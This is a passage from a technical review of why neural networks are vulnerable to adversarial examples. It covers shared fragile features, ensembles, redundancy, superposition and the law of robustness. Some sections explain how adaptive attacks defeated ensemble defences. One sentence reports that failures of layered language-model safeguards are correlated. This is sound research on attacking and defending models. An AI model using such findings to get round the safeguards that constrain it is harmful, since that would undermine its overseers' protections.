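Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. They trained five ResNet-50s on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random starting weights. They attacked one and measured how far each successful attack shifted the averaged output of the other four, which the attacker made no attempt to fool. On their scale, 0 means no shift, and 1 means a shift as large as the one between two ordinary images of the classes concerned.

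The table shows the share of successful attacks that barely moved the siblings (a shift below 0.10). The last two columns are for networks trained with sharpness-aware minimisation, a method that keeps the loss low even when the weights change slightly.

| Limit | Robust accuracy, ordinary training | Siblings nearly unmoved | Robust accuracy, sharpness-aware | Siblings nearly unmoved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
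| 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% | 79.1% | 27.8% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% | 7.5% | 16.2% |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% | 0.7% | 3.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.2% |

At the smallest limit, most successful attacks exploit a weakness that only one network has, so the assumption that the networks fail independently is roughly right. At the usual limit of 8/255, almost every successful attack also shifts the sibling networks by more than 0.10. A shift of that size doesn't necessarily fool them, so these figures are not transfer rates, but they show that the networks' failures are far from independent at this limit.

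Sharpness-aware training removed many of the peculiar weaknesses and raised robust accuracy at 1/255, but it made no difference at 8/255. Crawford and colleagues also estimated how large a perturbation must be to change the features that the siblings share. The average was 0.013 of the brightness range, or about 3 steps, with either method. Adversarial training raised it to 0.051, or about 13 steps.

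### Features that predict well but break easily

Why should networks with different weights share weaknesses? Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, attribute this to the data. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an input into a number. For a task with two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if

$$\mathbb{E}\left[y \cdot f(x)\right] \ge \rho$$

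for some positive $\rho$, meaning that its value tends to agree with the label. It is robustly useful if, for some positive $\gamma$,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min_{\delta \in S}\, y \cdot f(x+\delta)\right] \ge \gamma,$$

meaning that the agreement survives the worst perturbation in the permitted set $S$. A faint texture might satisfy the first condition and fail the second. Ordinary training rewards a network for using any feature that meets the first.

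To show that such fragile features exist, Ilyas and colleagues altered each CIFAR-10 training image slightly, so that a standard network assigned it to a randomly chosen class, and then labelled it as that class. A picture that still looked like a dog might be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on unaltered, correctly labelled ones. It got 63.3% right, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. In a harder version, they used the same wrong class for every image of a given class, so the visible features consistently pointed to the wrong answer. A network trained on this version still got 43.7% right.

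The perturbations must therefore have contained real information about the classes. If they had exploited only quirks of the first network, a second network could not have learned anything from them that applied to normal photographs.

The same experiment supports an explanation of why attacks on one network can also fool another. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on images altered to fool a ResNet-50. Attacks on the ResNet-50 also most often fooled normally trained versions of the designs that learned most from these images. We would expect this if those designs tend to pick up the same fragile features as the ResNet-50.

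This is a serious problem for the independence premise. Copies of a fragile feature are all fragile in the same direction, and retraining from different random weights doesn't remove the feature from the data. A wider network might also find more fragile features to use, because each one improves the network's accuracy on ordinary inputs.

Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that other kinds of adversarial example exist, and Crawford and colleagues confirm it by making attacks that fooled one network but not its siblings. Networks trained on two sets of these images, labelled as in the experiments above, got only 11.3% and 7.8% of normal test images right, about the same as guessing. Random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes restored the right answer about 86% of the time for these attacks, compared with 4.5% for ordinary ones. Averaging over copies of the network or over altered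 versions of the image should help against such attacks, but an attacker who can use the shared features does not need such attacks.

### A small flaw that all neurons share

Fragile features are sometimes linked to robust ones. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many fragile features respond to small patterns that look meaningless on their own but occur together with the patterns that robust features detect. In *Feature Purification*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) show how an otherwise robust feature can acquire a fragile part during training.

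They analyse a two-layer network with artificial data. Each input combines a few of $d$ basic patterns $M_1, \dots, M_d$, all perpendicular to one another, plus noise. Only about $k$ patterns appear in any input, and $k$ is much smaller than $d$. Allen-Zhu and Li prove that, after ordinary training, many neurons have weights of roughly the form

$$w_i \approx M_j + \frac{k}{d}\sum_{j' \ne j} c_{j'} M_{j'},$$

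where $c_{j'}$ reflects how pattern $j'$ bears on the correct label, and constant factors are left out. The first term is a clean detector for one pattern. The sum, which they call a dense mixture, contains a little of every other pattern.

Ordinary inputs contain too few patterns to affect the mixture much, so the mixture hardly reduces accuracy and training does little to remove it. But an attacker can add a small amount of every pattern at once. The mixture can respond about $\sqrt{d}$ times as strongly to this perturbation as to an ordinary input of the same length.

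The mixture points in much the same direction in every neuron because each training step adds to a neuron's weights whatever correlates with the label on average, which depends on the data, not the random starting weights. The same perturbation therefore also fools separately trained networks. The proof allows unlimited training data and assumes more neurons than patterns, so neither overfitting nor a shortage of neurons can explain the weakness.

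By the averaging formula, even a small common part can let an attacker move the neurons' average much further. Suppose $d = 10{,}000$ and $k = 27$, which is close to the ratio in Allen-Zhu and Li's main theorem, with the constants set to 1 and the thresholds below which neurons stay silent ignored. If 10,000 neurons each detected a different pure pattern, $r$ would be 0 and an attacker could move their average by $0.01e$. The mixture raises $r$ to only about 0.07, but the attacker can then move the average by about $0.27e$, or 27 times as far.

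Adversarial training removes the mixtures, a process Allen-Zhu and Li call feature purification. They prove that, for a suitable range of perturbation sizes, attacks almost always succeed after ordinary training and almost never after adversarial training, even though the weights change only slightly. In an experiment on CIFAR-10, a ResNet-34 had over 80% ordinary accuracy and 0% robust accuracy before adversarial training, and over 65% and 42% respectively afterwards. Most neurons' weights still pointed in much the same direction as before.

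The two explanations differ on whether the fragile part is useful. In Ilyas and colleagues' account, it predicts the label and a network loses accuracy without it, while in Allen-Zhu and Li's proof it contributes almost nothing. The ResNet-34's lower ordinary accuracy suggests that real networks lose something useful along with the mixtures. In both accounts, adversarial training works by weakening what the copies have in common, not by adding more copies.

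### Ensembles as defences

An ensemble is redundant by design because it combines the answers of several models or defences. Its builders can also try to make the members differ. If the members failed independently under attack, even an ensemble of weak members should be strong.

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested three such combinations. Two used components chosen to complement one another, and the third joined three unrelated defences. An attacker who took the whole combination into account defeated each of the three combinations with small perturbations. *Where Does the Robustness Come from?* (2020) reports a similar result for an ensemble in which each member receives a differently transformed version of the image.

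A recent defence called "ensemble everything everywhere" comes closer to redundancy within one network. It feeds the network copies of the image at several resolutions, adds random noise, and combines the votes of classifiers attached to several layers. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) found a robust accuracy of 62% on CIFAR-10 with the standard set of attacks at 8/255, but only 11% with attacks adapted to the defence. On CIFAR-100 the figure fell from 48% to 14%.

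Most of the apparent robustness arose because the randomness and the voting rule made the loss too jagged for a standard attack to find the small harmful perturbations that existed. When the team prepared attacks on a version that averaged the votes, many of those attacks also worked on the original. The remaining 11%, measured on 100 images, is still better than the near-zero score of an ordinary network. The several views and layers may therefore provide a little real protection, but far less than the first test suggested.

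*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) examined seven safeguards for language models. It could not distinguish the correlation between any two safeguards' failures from the correlation between two runs of the same attack on an unprotected model.

One possible defense is to train the members to have different gradients. *Reducing Adversarial Example Transferability Using Gradient Regularization* (2019) considers two models with perpendicular gradients. A small attack aimed at one then has little effect on the other, but an attacker can still harm both by moving along the average of the two gradients. With $m = 2$ and $r = 0$, the formula gives a shift of $0.71e$ in each. Making the gradients point in opposite directions would stop a one-step attack from fooling both models, but this assumes that the models behave almost linearly near the input, which the paper notes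 is hard to establish for neural networks.

Low transfer is a weaker property than joint robustness. When transfer is low, an attack on one ensemble member tends to fail against the others, but an attacker who knows the whole ensemble can attack all the members together.

### Does redundancy cause vulnerability or accompany robustness?

Two studies seem to conflict on whether redundancy hurts robustness. In *One Bit Matters*, Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2018) describe adversarial examples as the abuse of redundancy and recommend reducing it. *On the Properties of Adversarially-Trained CNNs*, whose duplicate count appears in the first section, finds more redundancy in more robust networks.

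Wang and colleagues define redundancy in terms of information. Let $T(X)$ be the features that a network extracts from an input $X$, and let $H$ be entropy, a measure of how much information something carries. Their definition is

$$R = H(T(X)) - H(T_{\min}(X)),$$

where $T_{\min}$ contains the least information that still predicts the label as well as $X$ does. If a layer for recognising dogs also records the brightness of the background, and brightness has no bearing on the answer, that record is redundant.

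They prove that if a network's features contain all the relevant information and adversarial examples exist, then $R$ is greater than zero. The proof replaces the features of every adversarial example with those of an ordinary input. The resulting features carry less information but still predict the label, so the original features were not minimal.

In a toy example from the paper, a small network has to decide whether two binary inputs are equal, but it also receives a third, irrelevant input. Wang and colleagues tried nine settings of the two weights attached to the third input. Only the setting that ignored it completely gave the right answer in all eight possible cases, and each of the others failed in four or six. *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers against Adversarial Examples* had made a similar point about unnecessary features.

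The theorem shows that redundancy is necessary for adversarial examples, but not that it is sufficient. Almost all practical networks, including robust ones, keep some information that their tasks don't need, so redundancy alone is a weak way to tell robust networks from fragile ones.

Wang and colleagues also estimated the entropy of the last layer's features in networks trained with different proportions of adversarial examples. The estimate fell as the networks became more robust. But they used only attacks that succeeded, and fewer and probably different attacks succeed against a more robust network. Some of the fall may therefore come from the change in which images were measured.

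The later study, *On the Properties of Adversarially-Trained CNNs*, counts duplicates and also averages the cosine similarity between all active feature maps. Both measures were higher in image networks trained against larger perturbations, most clearly in networks with more capacity.

These results don't conflict, because an exact duplicate adds no entropy. A layer with one unit and a layer with a hundred copies of that unit carry the same information, so they have the same $R$, even though only the second has duplicates. A layer that records many irrelevant but distinct details has a high $R$ and no duplicates. In a layer of fixed width, more duplicates leave room for fewer distinct signals, so entropy could well fall as duplication rises. This is only a possible reconciliation, because the two teams used different networks and inputs and neither has tested it.

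Robust networks contain more duplicates, but this doesn't show that redundancy makes them robust. The 2022 study started from the use of redundant signals in error-correcting codes, which protect messages against noise. But it also found more duplicates in wide networks with ordinary training, and width doesn't make those networks robust to attack at the usual limits. Adversarial training may instead create duplicates by discouraging fragile features, which leaves fewer distinct features to fill the same number of maps. The study itself suggests that duplication reduces a network's effective capacity and pushes it towards simple features such as colour.

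Another of its experiments counts against the idea that the duplicates themselves provide the protection. The team froze every layer of an adversarially trained ResNet-18 except the final classifier, which they retrained on unaltered CIFAR-10 images. In one network, ordinary accuracy rose from 59% to 68%, while robust accuracy fell from 23% to 9%. Retraining changed only the weight that the classifier gave to each feature, so the feature maps, and hence the duplicates among them, stayed the same.

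## Overlapping features and what extra width changes

Extra width might make a network more robust by keeping its feature directions further apart, even if spare copies of features do not protect it. The benefit depends on how many features the layer stores, how many are active at once, and whether the combination of active features is random or chosen by an attacker.

### More features than dimensions

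A layer with $m$ dimensions can hold at most $m$ directions at right angles to one another, and many networks need far more. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, give the example of Llama 3 8B, a language model that chooses among more than 128,000 possible pieces of text using activations with only 4,096 dimensions. Its directions for these pieces of text must overlap. Representing more features than a layer has dimensions is called superposition.

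A network layer can represent more features than it has dimensions because a high-dimensional space fits many more nearly perpendicular directions than exactly perpendicular ones. For any fixed tolerance, the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension, as Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) explain in *Toy Models of Superposition*.

The cost is interference. Suppose that feature $i$ has strength $a_i$ and a direction $v_i$ of length 1, and that the layer's activations are the sum $h = \sum_i a_i v_i$. Reading feature $j$ with a dot product gives

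$$v_j \cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i\,(v_i \cdot v_j).$$

The first term is the feature's own activation, and the sum is the interference from all the others. The sum is usually small on ordinary inputs because most features are inactive and the positive and negative overlaps partly cancel. Many networks also subtract a small amount from the result and then apply a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. This removes weak interference.

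*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives a small example of when overlapping features can be recovered and when they can't. Three features are assigned directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, so each pair overlaps by −½. If one feature is active, the readouts of the other two are negative and the ReLU sets them to zero, so all three values are exactly right. If all three are equally active, their directions cancel and the activations are the same as when none is active, so no readout can tell the two cases apart. The network loses little by this arrangement if all three features rarely occur together, but an attacker may be able to produce the combination on purpose.

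### A worked example at width 4,096

Suppose a layer has 4,096 dimensions and its feature directions are random. The overlap between two directions averages zero and has a typical size of $1/\sqrt{4096} = 1/64$, or about 0.016. Suppose also that the network is reading a feature that has strength 1 when present, while 100 other features are active, each with strength +1 or −1.

If the signs are random, the contributions mostly cancel, and the total disturbance is typically $\sqrt{100}/64$, or about 0.16. An attacker who chooses the signs can give every contribution the same sign. The average absolute value of a random overlap is about 0.8 times its typical size, so the disturbance becomes $100 \times 0.8/64$, or about 1.25, which is enough to make an absent feature look present or to hide one that is there.

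Quadrupling the width halves every overlap and so halves both disturbances. The attacker's advantage over chance stays at a factor of eight, because it depends only on the number of active features.

| Width | Other active features | Random signs | Signs chosen by an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 100 | 0.16 | 1.25 |
| 16,384 | 100 | 0.08 | 0.62 |
| 16,384 | 400 | 0.16 | 2.49 |

The last row omits the most questionable assumption, that a wider network has no more features active at once. If the wider network uses its extra width to detect four times as many features in the same input, ordinary interference does not fall and the attacker's disturbance doubles.

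The example also assumes a purely linear readout and an attacker who can set the sign of every active feature. Real attackers change pixels or words and may not be able to control a hundred features separately, so 1.25 could be too high. It could also be too low, because the attacker in the example can't choose which features to activate. If the layer stores 100,000 features, activating the hundred that overlap most with the target could disturb it by about 5.6.

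A limit on the total size of the change gives a simpler result. Suppose the layer stores $M$ features in $m$ dimensions, and the attacker can alter their strengths by a list of amounts whose total length is at most $e$. The largest possible change in one readout is

$$e\sqrt{1 + \sum_{i \ne j}(v_i \cdot v_j)^2} \approx e\sqrt{1 + \frac{M-1}{m}}.$$

Without overlap, the limit would be $e$. With 100,000 features in 4,096 dimensions, it is about $5e$, because the attacker adds up many small contributions, as when detectors are averaged in the previous section. The limit depends only on the number of features per dimension, so a network that doubles both its width and its number of features gains almost nothing.

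### Vulnerability as superposition forms

Elhage and colleagues found a similar dependence in small networks trained to compress a list of features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct it. A network kept only as many features as it had dimensions when features were often active, but it kept more when they were rarely active, for example by arranging five features in two dimensions like the corners of a pentagon.

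The team then allowed an attacker to change each input by up to a tenth of the average input's length. Vulnerability rose more than threefold as superposition formed, and closely followed the number of features per dimension. We would expect this from the formula above, since the networks' loss is a squared error and the square of the largest shift grows roughly as $M/m$.

Gradient-based searches for attacks often failed in these networks because, when features are very rare, the ReLUs output zero 99% of the time and provide no gradient. The team instead used the weights to calculate the best attack on each feature and kept the most harmful one. A weaker test would have made the networks with the most superposition look more robust than they were.

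More training data would not necessarily solve the problem, because even with unlimited data, superposition would remain the best way for such a network to reconstruct ordinary inputs. However, Elhage and colleagues were hesitant to say how much of the vulnerability of practical networks comes from superposition.

### Why a lower average loss is not enough

Wider language models have less overlap, at least at their output. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) used a similar small network to explain why wider models predict text better. If a network represents all its features with some overlap, its loss comes mainly from the squares of the overlaps. These average about $1/m$ in a network of width $m$, so the loss should fall in inverse proportion to the width. The small network's loss did so for a wide range of feature frequencies, but not when a few features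 were far more common than the rest.

They then examined four families of open language models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia) with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each piece of text in a model's vocabulary as a feature and found that the mean squared overlap at the output fell roughly as $1/m$. They also separated out the part of the loss that depends on model size, which fell as $1/m^{0.91 \pm 0.04}$, close to the predicted exponent of 1.

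This is good evidence that width reduces interference on average, though Shi and colleagues note that the analysis did not measure the middle layers and that matching exponents do not prove the mechanism. It is much weaker evidence about how width affects attacks. In the worked example, quadrupling the width cuts the typical squared disturbance to a quarter, as the $1/m$ rule predicts, but only halves the shift an attacker can cause.

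To keep the disturbance from 100 active features below 0.1, a network with random feature directions needs a width of about 10,000 if the signs are random and about 640,000 if an attacker chooses them. For any fixed limit on the disturbance, the required width grows in proportion to the number of active features when the signs are random, and to the square of that number when an attacker chooses them.

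Shi and colleagues report a theorem by Garg and colleagues that makes this nearly unavoidable for a linear readout. If one fixed readout must be accurate for every combination of $k$ active features, the width must grow almost as $k^2$. The proof assumes that $k$ is small compared with the total number of features. Decoders that search for the few features that best explain the activations can work with a width roughly proportional to $k$, but they solve a new optimisation problem for every input, which an ordinary layer does not do.

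Training also affects where the overlaps fall. In the experiments of Elhage and colleagues, features that occur together tended to be at right angles, and features that never occur together tended to point in opposite directions. This arrangement lowers interference on ordinary inputs but cannot remove all overlap, because the squared overlaps between $M$ unit vectors in $m$ dimensions add up to at least $M(M-m)/m$, counting each pair twice. Training can therefore move overlap to feature combinations that are rare in the training data, and an attacker has most reason to try those combinations.

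Liu and colleagues found that, among their small networks of the same width, those with more superposition had a lower loss. They suggest encouraging superposition so that smaller language models can match larger ones. If superposition does make networks easier to attack, models trained this way might predict text better but be less robust.

### Predicting attacks from the overlaps

If attacks exploit interference, they should be predictable from the feature directions. Stevinson and colleagues tested this with an artificial task in which each input contains evidence for several classes and the correct class is the one with the most evidence. Their network compresses the input $x$ into fewer dimensions than there are classes, $h = W_e x$, and gives class $c$ the score $w_c \cdot h$. Because the rule for the correct class is known, the team could recalculate the correct class after every attack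 and exclude attacks that had changed it.

An attacker who wants the network to choose class $t$ instead of class $s$ must raise the difference between their scores, $(w_t - w_s) \cdot W_e x$. For a perturbation of fixed length, the best direction is

$$\delta \propto W_e^{\top}(w_t - w_s).$$

In the trained networks, the evidence for each class enters $h$ along roughly the direction the network uses to score that class. The best attack therefore changes the evidence for any class $c$ in proportion to the overlap between $w_c$ and $w_t - w_s$. If all the class directions were perpendicular, the attack would change only the evidence for $s$ and $t$, but when they overlap, it also changes the evidence for classes that seem irrelevant.

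The team compared the attack directions given by this formula with those found by an ordinary step-by-step search. The cosine similarity between them was 0.97 with six classes in two dimensions, 0.96 with 30 classes in ten dimensions, and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30 dimensions. Random directions gave a cosine similarity of about zero.

The match is not decisive, because the formula gives the best attack on any linear network of this kind, with or without superposition. Experiments that changed the overlap are more convincing. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, it learned perpendicular directions, and all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. At a fixed width, robust accuracy fell steadily as the team added classes. When they forced one class to keep a direction perpendicular to all the others, attacks between the remaining classes did not change the evidence for that class.

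These results may also explain why attacks transfer between networks. The best attack depends only on the overlaps, so two networks whose directions differ by a rotation have the same best attack. Stevinson and colleagues varied how strongly the inputs were correlated and trained networks from different random starting weights. With independent inputs, the networks arranged their directions differently from one another, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When evidence for each class tended to appear with evidence for one partner class, 33% transferred. When a single cyclic pattern linked all the classes, the networks learned almost identical arrangements and 98% transferred.

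Ilyas and colleagues attribute the transfer of adversarial examples between networks to fragile features that different networks learn from the same data. Transfer may also occur because networks share the same overlaps between features. Both causes can act at once, because correlations in the data may determine both which features a network learns and how it arranges them.

#### Tests on vision transformers

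The team then trained vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, on four sets of photographs. They put a narrow layer, or bottleneck, just before the final classifier. For each successful attack at a perturbation limit of 2/255, they measured how much the perturbation raised or lowered each class's score and compared this with the pattern expected from the overlaps between class directions. For instance, an attack that changed the prediction from "truck" to "car" also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship".

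The table gives the correlation between the measured and predicted patterns, excluding the original and target classes, which would match almost automatically.

| Dimensions per class | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| 0.3 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| 1.0 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.33 |

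Overlap therefore strongly affects the form of an attack when the bottleneck is tight. But Shi and colleagues report that the CIFAR-10 networks' robustness to attack stayed low and roughly flat as the bottleneck changed. Extra width seems to have reduced the side effects on other classes without making the networks much harder to fool.

That would make sense if the attacker had other weaknesses to use. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary. They expect an attack to exploit whichever weakness needs the smallest perturbation, which may be superposition when capacity is short and something else otherwise.

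A wide network may also use only a few of its available dimensions. When the team increased weight decay in vision transformers with 384 dimensions and no bottleneck, the number of directions needed to account for 95% of the variation in activations fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation between predicted and measured patterns rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Extra units can separate features only if training spreads the features across them. Jha and Reagen found that wider language-model layers gain mainly weak directions, which is a reason to doubt that this happens automatically.

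Weight decay had the opposite effect in the small networks of Liu and colleagues, where increasing it reduced superposition. Those networks could drop rare features, but a classifier with ten classes cannot drop a class without losing accuracy, so it has to fit the same ten directions into less space.

### Does adversarial training reduce superposition?

If overlap between features makes networks vulnerable, training them against attacks should reduce that overlap. Elhage and colleagues found that it did in their small networks, but superposition disappeared only when the attacks were as large as 80% of the input's length.

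In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) studied whether superposition and adversarial vulnerability affect each other in networks that compress 100 features into 20 dimensions. Making the features rarer increased superposition, and vulnerability generally rose with it. Adversarial training lowered both. In one comparison, the average interference between features was about twice as high in an ordinary network as in a robust one.

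The amount of superposition did not completely determine robustness, and the way features overlapped also seemed to matter. Vulnerability dropped sharply when features settled into opposite pairs, even though the networks were then storing more features than they had dimensions. This is probably because each feature in a pair overlaps only with its opposite, and activating the opposite pushes the first feature's readout below zero, where the ReLU outputs zero. The adversarially trained networks were also often more robust than expected from their level of superposition.

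The evidence from a practical network is weaker. Nobody knows the full list of features in a ResNet-18, so Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns a long list of directions and is trained to rebuild each set of activations from only a few of them. More overlap between features should make this harder. The autoencoders rebuilt activations more accurately for ResNet-18s trained against larger perturbations. Attacked images also activated more of the autoencoder's features than ordinary images did. In the network's last stage, the average number of active features rose from 126 to 351 under a multi-step attack but hardly changed under a one-step attack.

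The reconstruction error is only a proxy for superposition. Gorton and Lewis could not think of another change in the networks that would lower it, but an increase in duplicate features might. *On the Properties of Adversarially-Trained CNNs* found more near-duplicate feature maps in robust networks, and a layer full of duplicates should be easier to rebuild whether or not its features overlap less. The experiment also doesn't establish that superposition causes vulnerability, because Gorton and Lewis changed robustness and observed the activations. They would need to change superposition and observe robustness, which they acknowledge they have no way to do in a real network.

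#### Wide networks can gain features

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that adversarial training does not always reduce the number of features. They also used sparse autoencoders, but to estimate an effective number of features, $F$. The formula is the same as for Jha and Reagen's soft rank, except that it uses each feature's share of the total activation instead of each direction's share of the variance. $F$ is 4 when four features are equally active, and close to 1 when one of the four accounts for nearly all the activation. They measured superposition as $F$ divided by the number of neurons.

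They trained networks of several widths against attacks of increasing strength. With only two classes, the number of features rose by up to 100%. With ten classes, it often fell, by up to 60%. Greater width had the opposite effect to more classes. Networks with a single hidden layer of eight units lost features on every task, while those with 512 units gained features even with ten classes. The team concludes that adversarial training adds features when capacity is ample for the task and removes them when it is scarce.

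In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half their features, while the number of features in the late layers grew up to fourfold. This growth disappeared when the network was a quarter of the standard width. The growth at standard width conflicts with the simplest version of the superposition account, in which a network becomes robust by storing fewer features.

The conflict with Gorton and Lewis's ResNet-18 result may be smaller than it seems. Their networks had to distinguish 1,000 ImageNet classes, which may put a ResNet-18 in the scarce regime, whereas the ten CIFAR-10 classes leave it with spare capacity. The two teams also measured different things, and neither measured overlap directly. A network could store more features and still be more robust if those features were arranged so that their interference did less harm.

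The feature counts depend on how the team trained the autoencoders, so only comparisons made with the same settings are meaningful. In some networks, moderate adversarial training raised the count and stronger training lowered it, which Bereska and colleagues cannot explain. Still, the results suggest that a wide network may have room to learn additional features that help it resist attacks, a benefit that does not depend on keeping existing features further apart.

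#### Which features robust networks drop

In August 2026, *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* by Elimadi offered an explanation for why the number of features sometimes falls. Using the same design of 100 features in 20 dimensions, Elimadi found that adversarially trained networks left out more features. The omitted features tended to interfere more with the rest.

Elimadi tested whether these were the fragile features described by Ilyas and colleagues by making 30 features strong (multiplied by 6) and 70 weak (multiplied by 0.2). The adversarially trained networks dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four sparsity levels, while ordinary networks dropped none at two of those levels.

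This result is neat largely because of the experiment's design. The attacker could change each input by a tenth of the average input's length, or roughly 1 with these settings, while a weak feature never exceeds 0.2. The attack could therefore overwhelm any weak feature, so keeping such features would do little to help a network trained against it. The experiment also covers only a narrow range of sparsity, chosen because adversarial training consistently removed more features there.

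Even so, it shows how vulnerability and superposition could fall together without overlap being the main cause of the vulnerability. If a network drops features because they are fragile, it has fewer left to fit into the same space, so superposition also falls.

### Objections to the superposition account

The same problem affects Elhage and colleagues' original result. Networks with more superposition also represent more features, and each extra feature gives an attacker something else to manipulate. Critics have argued that the number of features might therefore explain the rise in vulnerability without overlap. In Stevinson and colleagues' artificial task, attacks stopped affecting a class once its direction was perpendicular to the others, even though the class was still present, which partly answers this objection. Nobody has run a comparable experiment on a practical network.

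Another criticism of the measure of features per dimension, which is the sum of the squared weights divided by the width, is that it depends on the scale of the weights. In many networks, doubling one layer's weights and halving the next layer's would quadruple the measure without changing any output. This cannot happen in the small networks where Elhage and colleagues used the measure, because the same weights compress and reconstruct the features, which fixes their scale. However, this defense applies only to such networks. Bereska and colleagues found that the measure failed when they applied it to the weights of sparse autoencoders.

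The objection most relevant to size comes from a 2022 study by Huang and colleagues, which found that deep, narrow networks resisted attacks better than shallow, wide ones with the same number of parameters. If narrow layers have more superposition, and superposition causes vulnerability, the narrow networks should have been less resistant.

Defenders of the account question the first step, because two networks with the same number of neurons and the same features might have similar amounts of superposition whatever their shape. Critics answer that if each layer must carry a certain amount of information about the input, a narrow layer has to pack it more densely. The comparison cannot refute the account, because nobody measured the overlaps in those networks and their depth changed along with their width. But it suggests that, for a fixed number of parameters, the benefit of extra depth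 can exceed any benefit from keeping features further apart.

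## Does fitting data smoothly require a large network?

The remaining argument for size is the law of robustness, which concerns how smoothly a network's output changes with its input. If fitting the training data smoothly takes many more parameters than just fitting it, a small network cannot both fit its data closely and resist small perturbations.

The Lipschitz constant measures how gradual a function is. It is the largest rate at which the output can change per unit of change in the input, or the smallest $L$ for which

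$$|f(x) - f(x')| \le L\,\|x - x'\|$$

for every pair of inputs. Suppose that a network gives each input a score between −1 and 1, and that the sign of the score decides the class. If an input scores 0.8 and $L$ is 2, an attacker must move the input by at least 0.4 to change the answer. If $L$ is 50, a move of 0.016 may be enough.

### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a lower limit on $L$ for models of a given size. They consider $n$ training examples, each consisting of $d$ numbers, and a model $f$ with $p$ parameters. The labels must contain some noise, meaning that the input $x$ does not completely determine the label $y$. The noise level $\sigma^2$ is the average variance of the label for a given input, and no model can have a lower expected squared error on new data. A model with a clearly lower error on its training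 data has therefore memorised some of the noise. With high probability, every such model satisfies

$$E_{\mathrm{train}} \le \sigma^2 - \tau \;\;\Longrightarrow\;\; \mathrm{Lip}(f) \gtrsim \frac{\tau}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}.$$

Here $E_{\mathrm{train}}$ is the model's mean squared error on the training data, $\mathrm{Lip}(f)$ is the Lipschitz constant of the model $f$, $\tau$ is how far the training error falls below the noise level, and $\gtrsim$ omits constant and logarithmic factors.

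Because $p$ is under a square root, quadrupling the number of parameters halves the bound. The table shows this for a dataset with the dimensions of CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images of 3,072 values each. The formula leaves out constants, so only the ratios between the bounds are meaningful.

| Parameters | $\sqrt{nd/p}$ |
|---|---|
| 50,000 (equal to $n$) | 55 |
| 200,000 | 28 |
| 800,000 | 14 |
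| 154 million (equal to $nd$) | 1 |

About $n$ parameters are enough to fit $n$ examples, by the classical rule of thumb. Fitting them with a Lipschitz constant that doesn't grow with the data's dimension $d$ takes about $nd$ parameters.

The theorem also requires that small changes in the parameters cause only small changes in the function, and that no parameter is enormous. The limit on parameter size is reasonable in practice, but Bubeck and Sellke construct three-layer networks with unlimited weights that violate the law. For two-layer networks with ReLU and similar activations, *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) proves the law without this limit, up to one logarithmic factor. In that setting, a smooth fit needs about one neuron per training example.

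### Isoperimetry and the proof

The last condition, isoperimetry, concerns how the inputs are distributed. A distribution satisfies it if, for every bounded function $f$ with Lipschitz constant $L$ and every $t \ge 0$,

$$\Pr\big[\,|f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f]| \ge t\,\big] \le 2\exp\left(-\frac{d\,t^2}{2cL^2}\right),$$

where $c$ is a constant that depends on the distribution. This means that a gradual function of many variables is almost constant. With $d = 3{,}072$ and $c = 1$, a function with $L = 1$ differs from its mean by 0.1 or more on at most about one input in two million. With $L = 10$, the formula gives a limit above 1, which rules out nothing. So only a steep function can take clearly different values on a large share of the inputs.

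High-dimensional Gaussian distributions and uniform distributions on spheres and cubes satisfy isoperimetry when suitably scaled. The theorem also covers mixtures of a limited number of such distributions, so the inputs may form separate clusters.

The proof is easiest to follow when the labels are random, each +1 or −1, and the model must fit them exactly. Suppose that there are only $N$ functions to choose from, all with Lipschitz constant at most $L$. Leaving out constants, the argument runs as follows:

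1. Choose one function before looking at the data. Its mean is at least 1 away from either +1 or −1. By isoperimetry, the function takes that distant value on a share of inputs no larger than about $\exp(-d/L^2)$.
2. About half of the examples have that value as their label. To fit them, all of these inputs must fall in the rare set. The inputs are independent, so the probabilities multiply to about $\exp(-nd/L^2)$.
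3. The probability that at least one of the $N$ functions fits is at most $N$ times as large, or $\exp(\log N - nd/L^2)$.
4. If $L$ is much smaller than $\sqrt{nd/\log N}$, this probability is close to zero. A function that fits must therefore have a Lipschitz constant of at least about $\sqrt{nd/\log N}$.

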